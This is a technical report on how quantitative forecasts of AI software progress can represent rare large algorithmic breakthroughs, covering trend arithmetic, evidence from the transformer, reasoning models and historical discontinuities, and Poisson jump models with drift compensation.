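# Representing breakthrough risk in quantitative forecasts of AI software progress

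## What a smooth-trend forecast assumes, and what counts as a breakthrough

Compute-based forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of capability by projecting how much computation will go into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More computation generally makes a better model, and better methods reach the same performance with less computation. Most published forecasts treat the improvement of methods as a steady trend and extend it into the future. Such a trend leaves out the rare, large discovery that delivers several years of ordinary progress at once, unless the forecaster deliberately adds it.

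### Efficiency, effective compute and orders of magnitude

Software efficiency is how much performance a model gets from each unit of training computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a model as more efficient than another if it needs less computation, in training or in use, to perform equally well; the forecasts discussed here concern training. Algorithmic progress is whatever raises efficiency, such as a new network design or better filtering of the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an innovation as shifting the whole curve to the left on a graph of capability against training computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that efficiency grows about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years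 later.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency relative to a base year. In an example from the funder Open Philanthropy's compute-centric framework for AI takeoff, one FLOP with 2025 software may be as useful as ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 physical FLOP with 2025 software would then amount to 10^26 effective FLOP, with 2020 as the base year.

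Efficiency gains multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and a gain by a factor m is log10(m) OOM. If efficiency grows 3.2 times a year, it grows by 0.5 OOM a year, or tenfold in two years. A doubling is 0.30 OOM, so at that rate efficiency doubles every 0.6 years (0.30 / 0.5), or about 7 months. Some papers instead report the halving time for the computation needed to reach a fixed performance, which equals the doubling time for efficiency. At the high end of published estimates, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one rate in all three units, as 1.76 OOM a year, about 60 times a year, and a halving every 2 months.

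### The arithmetic that most forecasts share

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a method common to several earlier models, including Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute is needed to train a given system, then projects when developers will have that much. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a compact version that uses its "Direct Approach" to estimate the requirement. Each simulated run multiplies algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and training spending, and transformative AI arrives in the first year that the product exceeds the requirement.

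In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum. Let G be the gain still required, in OOM, and g the total growth rate in OOM a year. If g is constant, the arrival time is

T = G / g.

The timing in a smooth-trend forecast depends only on G and the growth rate g. Halving g delays arrival by more years than doubling it saves. If G is 4 OOM, doubling g from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year brings arrival forward by four years, from 8 to 4, while halving it to 0.25 pushes arrival back by eight years, to 16.

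Researchers usually assume a constant rate before they look at the data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the size of its training set. They let the effective value of both quantities grow exponentially with the calendar year, so the fit could return only a single average rate (a halving of required computation about every 8 months). They also tried versions in which the formula's exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well. A good fit to a constant rate is therefore weak evidence that progress was smooth.

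Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, illustrate how much a forecast depends on keeping g constant. They forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments, so slower growth in computation also slows algorithmic progress. When they replaced the constant trend with OpenAI's spending projections, the forecast date for month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. Later milestones slipped further, because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

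Epoch AI's model allows for uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress by drawing a separate growth rate for each run. Each run also draws a ceiling on efficiency, and growth slows as efficiency nears it. But within a run, efficiency never jumps suddenly. Open Philanthropy's framework explicitly assumes that developers reach artificial general intelligence by improving and scaling up current approaches, and it leaves new algorithmic paradigms out of scope.

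### A running example

All later calculations use the following illustrative numbers. Software efficiency must rise by 4 OOM, a factor of 10,000. Physical computation is held fixed, so G and g refer to software alone. The trend is 0.5 OOM a year, close to the halving times of 6 to 8 months that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects from three sources. The median arrival is therefore 4 / 0.5 = 8 years from now.

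A version of this forecast with noise might treat each year's gain as an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, and assume that the forecaster knows the mean exactly. Good and bad years partly cancel, so after t years the total gain has a mean of 0.5t and a standard deviation of 0.15√t. After 4 years, the mean is 2 OOM and the standard deviation is 0.30 OOM. A gain of 4 OOM by then would be 2 OOM above the mean, or about 6.7 standard deviations. The normal distribution gives this a probability of roughly one in 75 billion.

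A very late arrival is just as improbable under these assumptions. After 16 years, twice the median, the expected gain is 8 OOM with a standard deviation of 0.60, so a total still below 4 OOM would again be 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. About 90 percent of the probability falls between a little under seven years and nine and a half. No one should be that confident about AI eight years ahead. The confidence comes from assuming that the slope is known exactly and that errors are small and independent, so estimating the median more carefully would not reduce it.

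Increasing the noise does not fix this. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.6 OOM, the probability of arrival within 4 years would be about 5 percent, which looks more reasonable. But software efficiency would then fall in about one year out of five, and there is little reason for it to fall, since developers can keep using last year's methods. The example lacks a way for progress to run far ahead of trend, or far behind it, without large swings from year to year.

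### A definition that allows counting

"Breakthrough" is a loose word, and two people can agree on the whole history of a field and still disagree about how many it contains. To count breakthroughs, a forecaster has to state the trend, a time window, a size and a scale of computation. The excess gain over a window of w years is then

excess = (rise in log efficiency at the reference scale) − g × w,

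and a breakthrough is an excess above some threshold. Take a window of one year and a threshold of 1 OOM. On the example's trend, efficiency would have to rise by 1.5 OOM within a year, about 32-fold, to qualify.

AI Impacts, which studied abrupt progress across many technologies, used a related rule. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity as the years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the rise would equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and the discontinuity would be 95 years. A field that stagnates for a century and then catches up with its old trend therefore has no discontinuity. AI Impacts recorded discontinuities of more than 10 years and set apart those of more than 100. A researcher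 also judged whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend rather than a stray point in a series too sparse or irregular to predict.

Measuring breaks in years of progress makes ships comparable with explosives, but the thresholds are too coarse for forecasting AI software. A forecaster of AI software has reason to care about much smaller breaks than a historian of technology does. On the example's trend, ten years of progress is 5 OOM, which is more than the 4 OOM needed to reach the goal. A jump of 1 OOM is only two years of progress, but it would cover a quarter of that distance.

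The efficiency gain from an innovation can depend on the scale of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old and a new training method through a function f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) of computation to match what the old one achieves with C. A claim such as "thirty times more efficient" gives the value of f at only one chosen scale. For some innovations, the choice of scale hardly matters. Layer normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, has helped consistently across model sizes, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

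The measured size of some innovations depends heavily on the scale at which they are tested. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs, which process text one step at a time and were standard before 2017, and small transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to the computation typical of 2017, the advantage was about 77 times, and at 2023 levels it was 352 times for an early style of transformer. The same invention therefore ranges from 0.9 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, so it can fall below a breakthrough threshold at one scale and well above it at another. The larger figures depend on extending a fitted curve far beyond the models the researchers trained, and they warn that the multipliers are sensitive to the curve's exponent.

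The trend has a similar weakness because it depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each input. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who takes the trend from one baseline and the size of a breakthrough from another will therefore calculate a meaningless excess over the trend.

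### Jumps, regime changes and noise

Efficiency can depart from its trend in two ways. In a jump, the level rises once and growth continues at the old rate. In a regime change, the growth rate rises or falls and stays at its new value. Economists have long made this distinction. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of American economic series and the slowdown after 1973 as a change in slope, with ordinary fluctuations around the trend before and after each break. He showed that standard tests can mistake a series with a single break in an otherwise steady trend for one in which every shock is permanent. A forecaster who makes that mistake about AI software will treat a single large event as ordinary variation.

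It can be hard to tell a jump from a regime change. Suppose researchers measure log efficiency every two years and find 0, 1, 2 and then 4 OOM, where the old trend pointed to 3. With yearly noise of 0.15 OOM, the extra 1 OOM is nearly five standard deviations for a two-year gain, so measurement noise is a poor explanation. But a one-time jump of 1 OOM and a lasting increase in the growth rate both fit the four measurements perfectly.

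| Year | Observed (OOM) | One jump of 1 OOM, growth stays at 0.5 a year | Growth doubles to 1 OOM a year after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | not yet known | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | not yet known | 7 | 10 |

By year 12 the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand, though the data up to year 6 don't favor either. With a threshold of 1 OOM, both histories contain a breakthrough if the window is two years, but if it is one year, only the jump counts, provided that it happened within a single year. The faster regime doesn't count then because it is never more than 0.5 OOM a year above the old trend. To settle such cases, AI Impacts researchers adopted a convention of leaving the expected growth rate roughly unchanged after one break and starting a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

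Real data are harder to interpret because the noise is also unknown. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score and looked for a date when its growth rate changed. They found one in April 2024, when growth nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. They also ran the procedure on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and on average it reported one 38 percent of the time. The score depends on computation as well as software, so even a real change in its growth rate may not be a regime change in efficiency. A one-time gain that reached successive models over a year or so would also look much like a regime change for a while.

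### Three ways to fill the tails

A forecaster who thinks the baseline gives too little probability to extreme outcomes can change the model in three ways. A jump process adds one-time gains to the trend at random dates, with a stated chance per year (the hazard rate) and distribution of sizes. A fat-tailed prior keeps the straight line but treats its slope as unknown, and gives very high or very low rates far more probability than a normal distribution would. A mixture puts part of the probability on the trend continuing and the rest on a change to a faster or slower trend.

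## Evidence on how often large algorithmic gains occur

All three methods need estimates of how often progress breaks from its trend and how large the breaks are, but no one has a long list of measured breakthroughs in software efficiency. The datasets with many breaks measure other things, such as test scores or the height of buildings. The data on software efficiency cover little more than a decade and contain perhaps one breakthrough.

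### Records on machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements on the previous best result across 435 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, up to November 2021. They expressed each error rate R as log odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 percent counts for about as much as cutting it from 50 to 33 percent. Their model for the size of an improvement is

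ln(size) = α + β ln(t) + ε,

where t counts the improvements on that benchmark so far and ε is a normally distributed residual. Each benchmark has its own α, but the model assumes that all these values come from a single normal distribution. This "random effects" assumption lets a benchmark with only three or four records borrow information from the rest. The estimate of β was about −0.57, so a typical tenth improvement is roughly a quarter the size of the first. Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it with a mean error of 10.6 percent, against 16.9 percent for a forecast of no improvement.

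The useful number for breakthrough risk is the standard deviation of ε, which is about 1. The top of the 95 percent range for the next improvement is therefore about 54 times the bottom. An improvement 7.4 times the median size (e^2) is two standard deviations out, and about 2 percent of the model's actual errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements an order of magnitude above the recent size happen at most about once in fifty. If the errors are exactly normal with a standard deviation of 1, an improvement a full ten times the recent size would happen closer to once in ninety.

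This figure compares an improvement with other improvements, so it isn't the chance of a tenfold gain in efficiency. Suppose a typical record on some benchmark reflects an efficiency gain of 0.03 OOM, about 7 percent. A record ten times larger might then reflect 0.3 OOM, or a doubling of efficiency, which is far short of a breakthrough in the running example. Teams also set many records without better algorithms, often by training a larger model for longer. The one-in-fifty rate is also per record, and the average benchmark in the dataset has fewer than four improvements, so most benchmarks would never have shown an outsized one.

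The model also leaves out lasting changes of pace. Erdil and Sevilla developed their method on speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because the record series there are much longer. They had 25 series with at least 50 records each, 1,731 records in all. A few of these series switched abruptly from slow to faster progress, and none clearly did so twice. They judged these switches too few to test any model of trend breaks. They tried hidden Markov models, in which a series moves between unobserved states, but the fitted models tended to become deterministic and did no better than a simple regression. A forecaster of AI software has only one series, shorter than most of these, and so has even less chance of estimating from it how often such breaks occur.

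Treating research as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of ideas could get around the shortage, but if researchers draw at a constant rate, this model predicts that records become scarce faster than they do in Erdil and Sevilla's data. In the model, a draw sets a record when it beats all earlier ones, so a fat-tailed distribution would produce occasional leaps. If the current record is in the top 10 percent of the distribution, beating it takes ten more draws on average. The new record will lie around the top 5 percent, so the next one takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that in the long run the gap between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time, which puts the tenth record somewhere around the 22,000th draw. In their data, the gaps stay roughly constant or lengthen slowly.

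Changing the shape of the distribution does not help, because the timing of records depends only on how the draws rank against each other. Instead, the draws have to come faster and faster. The economist Charles Jones gets this acceleration by letting researchers combine known ideas, so that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that a modeler who can choose both the distribution and the rate of sampling can reproduce any sequence of records. A modeler therefore can't infer from the records how fat the tail of idea quality is without separately measuring how fast the rate of sampling grows.

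### The transformer as the main case

Studies of language-model training measure the right quantity, but they cover few events. In a 2024 study of 231 language models, Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of algorithmic progress had changed. They estimated separate doubling times for efficiency before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. In the median estimates, progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer.

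That result is weak evidence of a regime change. The data before 2017 are sparse, so the earlier rate is uncertain, and one of five cutoffs may stand out by chance. The test also compares growth rates, and a one-time gain around 2017 could look like faster growth afterwards. The unremarkable results for the other years are equally weak evidence of smooth progress. Ho and colleagues describe the test as statistically under-powered, meaning it would often miss a real change.

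They also estimated the size of the transformer's contribution. At the scale of recent frontier models, a transformer needed 7.2 times less computation than the other designs in their data to reach the same performance, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of all the algorithmic gains they found over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They then repeated the analysis without transformers to estimate progress in the rest of the field. This removed half the data, and the interval for the doubling time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which includes both rapid progress and decline.

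Gundlach and colleagues studied the same history through ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more computation it then needs. Most of the changes they tested on a small transformer gave less than a 1.5-fold gain, and a handful approached or exceeded twofold. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave 7.9 times the efficiency of an LSTM, while multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of individual innovations can therefore overstate their joint effect, in this case by 0.44 orders of magnitude.

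The results differ at larger scales. For training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or 72 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another 16 percent, a factor of 3.7, comes from a change in how developers divide computation between larger models and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most extra computation into larger models, but DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues estimate a similar gain from this change, of two to four times. All the other innovations together account for a factor of 2.6.

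By these estimates, most of the progress came from one invention. Gundlach and colleagues call it more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential. The extrapolation starts from models with at most 29 million parameters, but the two largest contributions still make up most of the total when the researchers vary the estimated difference in scaling exponents by 25 percent either way. The total also leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into units, because their estimated effects were too uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a larger gain of about 22,000 times, and a long tail of small innovations may explain some of the difference. Even if small innovations explained the whole difference, the transformer would account for 59 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

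### Whether the transformer counts as a breakthrough

The table shows whether each estimate of the transformer's gain meets the running example's threshold of 1 OOM above trend within a year, assuming the whole gain arrived within one year. The first four rows come from Gundlach and colleagues and the last from Ho and colleagues.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain in efficiency | OOM | Excess over trend (OOM) | Breakthrough? |
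|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, easier performance target | 7.9 times | 0.90 | 0.40 | No |
| Small models, harder performance target | 29 times | 1.46 | 0.96 | Narrowly not |
| Extrapolated to training runs of 2017 | 77 times | 1.89 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Extrapolated to training runs of 2023 | 352 times | 2.55 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Fit to published results | 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) | 0.86 (0.52 to 1.66) | 0.36 (0.02 to 1.16) | Not at the central estimate |

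The change in how developers divided their computation was worth 0.57 OOM, barely more than a year's ordinary progress. So language-model training had either zero or one breakthrough between 2012 and 2023, depending on the scale and the method of measurement. Forecasters who base a jump rate on that history therefore partly choose how many jumps to count.

The two studies disagree widely even at the same scale. At 10^22 FLOP, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.6 times, about one fiftieth of the 352 times extrapolated from Gundlach and colleagues' results. Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, while Ho and colleagues compared them with a mixture of other designs, some of them newer. Ho and colleagues also modeled the transformer as lowering error by a fixed proportion, which leaves little room for its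 advantage to grow with computation.

The dependence on scale also makes it harder to distinguish a jump from a regime change. If the extrapolation is right, the transformer brought a gain of 1.9 OOM at the scale of 2017, and its advantage over LSTMs then widened by 0.21 OOM a year as training runs grew. Measured against LSTMs, one invention therefore acted first as a jump and then as a faster trend. The faster trend lasts only while computation keeps growing, so under the running example's assumption of fixed physical computation, an invention like the transformer would produce only the jump.

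Holding computation fixed might even hide the jump, because an innovation whose benefits increase with scale can look modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may do worse than existing ones until someone pays for a large run. When a breakthrough enters the trend then depends on budgets as well as on when someone has the idea.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, offer a more recent test. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in frontier capability scores from that month and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as the worst possible one for a trend forecast, and every model that advanced the frontier afterward was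 a reasoning model.

The smooth trend held with a small error despite a change of method, at least over one year. This is consistent with the estimated size of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a calculation by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to about ten times as much computation in pretraining, the long first stage of training, but made the model substantially more expensive to run. A gain of 1 OOM within a year is 0.5 OOM above the example's trend, which is half the excess that a breakthrough requires.

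Over a longer period, the pace of progress seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in April 2024 in its capabilities index, which is an updated version of the Rosetta Stone paper's scores. That paper reports the same break. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 40 percent acceleration, starting in October 2024, in the growth of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. An error in those early scores would change the slope before the break, and therefore the size of the acceleration.

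Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves by how well each predicts data left out of the fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to known data. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post on measuring AI ability, argues that the same measurement artifact could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the index and METR's series, because the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do.

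April 2024 is also early for the usual explanation of the acceleration. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, but o1-preview was released five months after that date. According to the post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a fit to METR's data puts the change even earlier, around February or March, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster line. Either reasoning was only part of the cause or the date is wrong by several months. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a model with a single breakpoint allows.

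A rough calculation can distinguish a single jump in efficiency from a lasting change in the rate of growth. Within a family of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in training computation raised the capability score in the Rosetta Stone paper by about 0.39 points on average. After April 2024, the score grew 0.34 points a year faster than before. A single tenfold gain in efficiency that spread gradually through new models would explain about 14 months of this faster growth (10 to 16 months depending on the Llama generation), or until about the middle of 2025. But Epoch AI's index still shows the faster pace at least until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 19 months after the break. A single jump of this size therefore looks too small to explain the whole period, and a lasting change in the growth rate or a series of smaller gains is more likely.

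The 2024 acceleration in capability scores is a reason to give more weight to regime change in software efficiency. It can't be used to measure how fast efficiency would grow in a new regime, because capability scores also rise with spending on training.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the same history with two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The growth rate of base models peaks just after o1-preview appears, and reasoning then drives further gains until it levels off too. On this account, a long exponential trend is a series of breakthroughs, and capability plateaus unless another of similar size arrives. The paper's forecast and an exponential fit to METR's data nearly coincide until July 2026 and then diverge, so the data behind the paper could not distinguish between them.

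Later results do not show such a plateau, though they concern a narrower skill. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems judge research experiments, compared with human experts, and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. The fit includes models up to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. To look for a break in the trend, the researchers tested each model release date that left at least three models on either side and chose the one with the strongest statistical signal. They found a break in December 2025, after which the multiplier doubled every 2.3 to 4.8 months. Searching many dates for the strongest signal makes a false break more likely than testing one date fixed in advance, and three models provide little data for estimating a slope.

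### Base rates from other technologies

Because there are so few events in AI, a forecaster may look elsewhere for a base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the previous trend's rate, on at least one measure.

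Breaks of this largest kind occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend. They made up 1.4 percent of new data points but contributed 14 percent of all progress. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks. However, they examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed some breaks.

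The AI Impacts study counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. It found none in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. AlexNet's baseline consisted of only two years of earlier contest results. The ten-year threshold is too coarse for software efficiency and limits what the study's two AI cases can show, because a jump worth four years would not have been counted in either field.

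The frequency of discontinuities also depends heavily on the kind of measure. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the height of a building, which are desirable but far from the whole purpose of the product. Those trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Measures close to what the makers were trying to achieve, such as cotton ginned per person per day, averaged 0.3, though there were only six such measures. Software efficiency is probably closer to the second group, because developers save money directly when it rises.

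Some of the historical breaks changed the later rate of progress as well as the level. After the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 appeared in 1987, record superconducting temperatures rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, compared with 0.41 before. Annual growth in airspeed records rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour with the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956. A model that allows only one-time jumps would miss the change in rate, which is the larger part of such events.

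Other computer algorithms are a closer comparison than ships or aircraft. Ho and colleagues (2024) summarize a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. Many had stagnated while others had improved enormously, and 30 to 43 percent had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. The survey shows that many algorithms do not improve at a steady rate, but it does not report how often jumps occur.

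Critics also question the choice of baseline behind such counts. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant objects to picking the time window and the metric to suit a story about smooth progress. The count for British warship tonnage between 1637 and 1876 depends on the baseline, with eleven discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend and none against a hyperbolic curve.

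AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* nevertheless concludes that the default chance of a large discontinuity is quite low, and that the arguments for treating artificial general intelligence as an exception are uncompelling, though "not decisively so". One plausible reason for the low base rate is that when thousands of people work on a goal, they split it into many smaller problems. If a system needs all the parts to work, a large improvement in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With a hundred equal and independent streams of work, the relative spread of total progress is a tenth of that of a single stream.

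The calculation assumes that no single stream can dominate the total, but the transformer may have done so. The small gains in the ablation experiments are consistent with many minor contributions, but the extrapolated 72 percent from one invention is not. A defender could reply that language modeling was a much smaller field in 2017, so averaging should have a stronger effect now. The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning models came after investment had grown enormously, and it was smaller than the transformer's gain at the scale of 2017, but two events are too few to establish that jumps are shrinking.

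Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI risk, has argued that intelligence differs from other technologies because its returns can compound. A better AI system can do some of the research that produces the next one, and one insight may lead to several others. None of the trends AI Impacts studied involved a technology that did its own research to this degree, so the historical base rate isn't enough to show whether he is right. The usual reply is that this loop increases research effort, while progress per unit of effort may stay smooth. That distinction matters for studying how ideas accumulate, but a forecast in calendar years could still be far off. If research effort grows tenfold in a year, efficiency can rise far above its old trend without any exceptional idea.

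There is now some direct evidence of such an acceleration. According to the organization Globaia, METR estimated in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that progress there had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

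## Jump processes: breakthroughs as random arrivals

Even rare jumps can greatly raise the chance of an early arrival. In the running example, an average of one jump every twenty years raises the chance of arrival within four years from one in 75 billion to about 3 percent.

### Building the model

Let X(t) be the total gain in log efficiency after t years, in OOM. The model is

X(t) = d × t + σ × W(t) + (J1 + J2 + ... + JN).

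Here d is the smooth drift in OOM per year. The noise σW(t) is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√t, as in the earlier noisy forecast. N is the number of jumps up to year t, and each J is the size of one jump. With no jumps and a drift of 0.5, this is the smooth-trend forecast.

The number of jumps follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ a year, the chance of exactly n jumps in t years is

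P(N = n) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!.

The hazard rate is constant at λ, so a jump is as likely in the year after the last one as it is after thirty years without one. The wait between jumps averages 1/λ years.

The combination of a noisy trend and Poisson jumps comes from finance. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, added jumps to the standard model of stock prices because real prices had far more outliers than a log-normal distribution with constant variance allows. In his model, ordinary news moves the price gradually, while important news about a company arrives at random times, following a Poisson process, and makes the price jump. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt brought Poisson arrivals into growth theory in 1992, with a model in which research produces innovations at random times and each innovation raises productivity by a fixed factor.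 In this report, jumps in software efficiency only go up, unlike jumps in stock prices.

The mean and variance of the total gain are

mean = (d + λ × E[J]) × t

variance = (σ² + λ × E[J²]) × t,

where E denotes an average. The variance contains the average squared size, so jumps add uncertainty even if their size is known exactly, because their number is still random.

In the running example, λ is 0.05 a year and jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 OOM, so 37 percent of jumps exceed 1 OOM and 14 percent exceed 2 OOM. With a drift of 0.5 OOM a year, the total gain after four years has a mean of 2.2 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.70. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the chance of reaching 4 OOM at 0.5 percent. The jump model puts it about six times higher, so a forecaster can't replace the jumps with larger ordinary noise,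 even if the variance matches exactly.

The correct figure comes from considering each possible number of jumps separately, as Merton does for option prices. Over four years the drift supplies 2 OOM, so the jumps must supply the other 2. The chance of no jump is 82 percent, of one jump 16.4 percent, and of two jumps 1.6 percent. A single jump is large enough with probability e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, and two jumps together with probability 40.6 percent. One jump therefore contributes 2.2 percentage points to the chance of early arrival, two jumps contribute 0.7, and three or more contribute less than 0.1, for a total of 3.0 percent. This omits the yearly noise, which would add about 0.1 points. The calculations below also omit it unless noted.

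With more complicated assumptions, simulation is easier:

1. Draw the number of jumps in the coming month from a Poisson distribution with mean λ/12.
2. Draw a size for each jump, and add the sizes to the month's drift and noise.
3. Repeat month by month until the total reaches 4 OOM, and record the date.
4. Run the whole history 100,000 times and count the share of runs that arrive by each date.

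If λ is uncertain, the simulation can draw a new value at the start of each run and keep it for the whole run. Drawing a new value every month would average the uncertainty away. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error on a probability of 3 percent is about 0.05 percentage points, far less than the error from choosing λ.

The model adds almost nothing to the late tail of the arrival-date distribution. Upward jumps can only bring arrival forward, so without noise no run arrives later than it would under drift alone.

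### Compensation for jumps already in the trend

The trend of 0.5 OOM a year is based on historical data, so it already includes any jumps that happened in those years. Adding future jumps to the full trend counts jumps twice. In the example, this raises expected growth from 0.5 to 0.55 OOM a year, although there is no evidence in the record that progress will speed up.

Compensation removes the overlap by lowering the drift by the expected contribution of jumps:

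d = g − λ × E[J] = 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.45 OOM a year.

The drift now supplies only 1.8 OOM in four years, so jumps must supply the other 2.2 for arrival by then, and the chance of this falls from 3.0 to 2.5 percent. The median arrival moves from 8.0 to 8.9 years, even though expected growth is the same as in the original forecast. About 64 percent of runs have no jump in the first 8.9 years, and these all arrive at 8.9 years (4 / 0.45). A minority of runs with large jumps raises average growth to the original rate. Including the yearly noise moves the two medians earlier, to about 7.7 and 8.5 years, but compensation still delays the median by nearly the same amount.

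Merton's model includes a similar correction, which lowers the drift by λk, where k is the average proportional change in the price when a jump happens. His correction preserves the expected price, whereas the one above preserves the expected logarithm, and the two differ greatly for large jumps. If every jump is exactly tenfold, k is 9 and λk is 0.45 in natural-log units, or about 0.20 OOM. Merton's correction would therefore cut the drift from 0.5 to 0.30 OOM a year, while the one above cuts it to 0.45 OOM. Researchers usually estimate the trend in software efficiency from logarithms, so the forecaster should compensate in logarithms too.

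Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, draw the same distinction for a model in which all software progress comes from jumps. They also show that models with the same trend can differ in how long software takes to double for the first time. If the trend is equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months and every jump is twofold, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. If the jumps are tenfold and correspondingly rarer, it takes about 15 months on average, because software doesn't improve until the first jump arrives.

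A forecaster can't estimate the right drift from a short record either. In the compensated example, 61 percent of decades contain no jump. A trend fitted to such a decade would show growth of 0.45 OOM a year, compared with 0.55 for a decade with one jump of 1 OOM. Merton describes a similar problem for an investor who sells options and hedges them in the standard way. The investor earns slightly more than expected in quiet periods but takes a large loss when the price jumps, and no finite variance in the old formula would have protected the investor from that loss.

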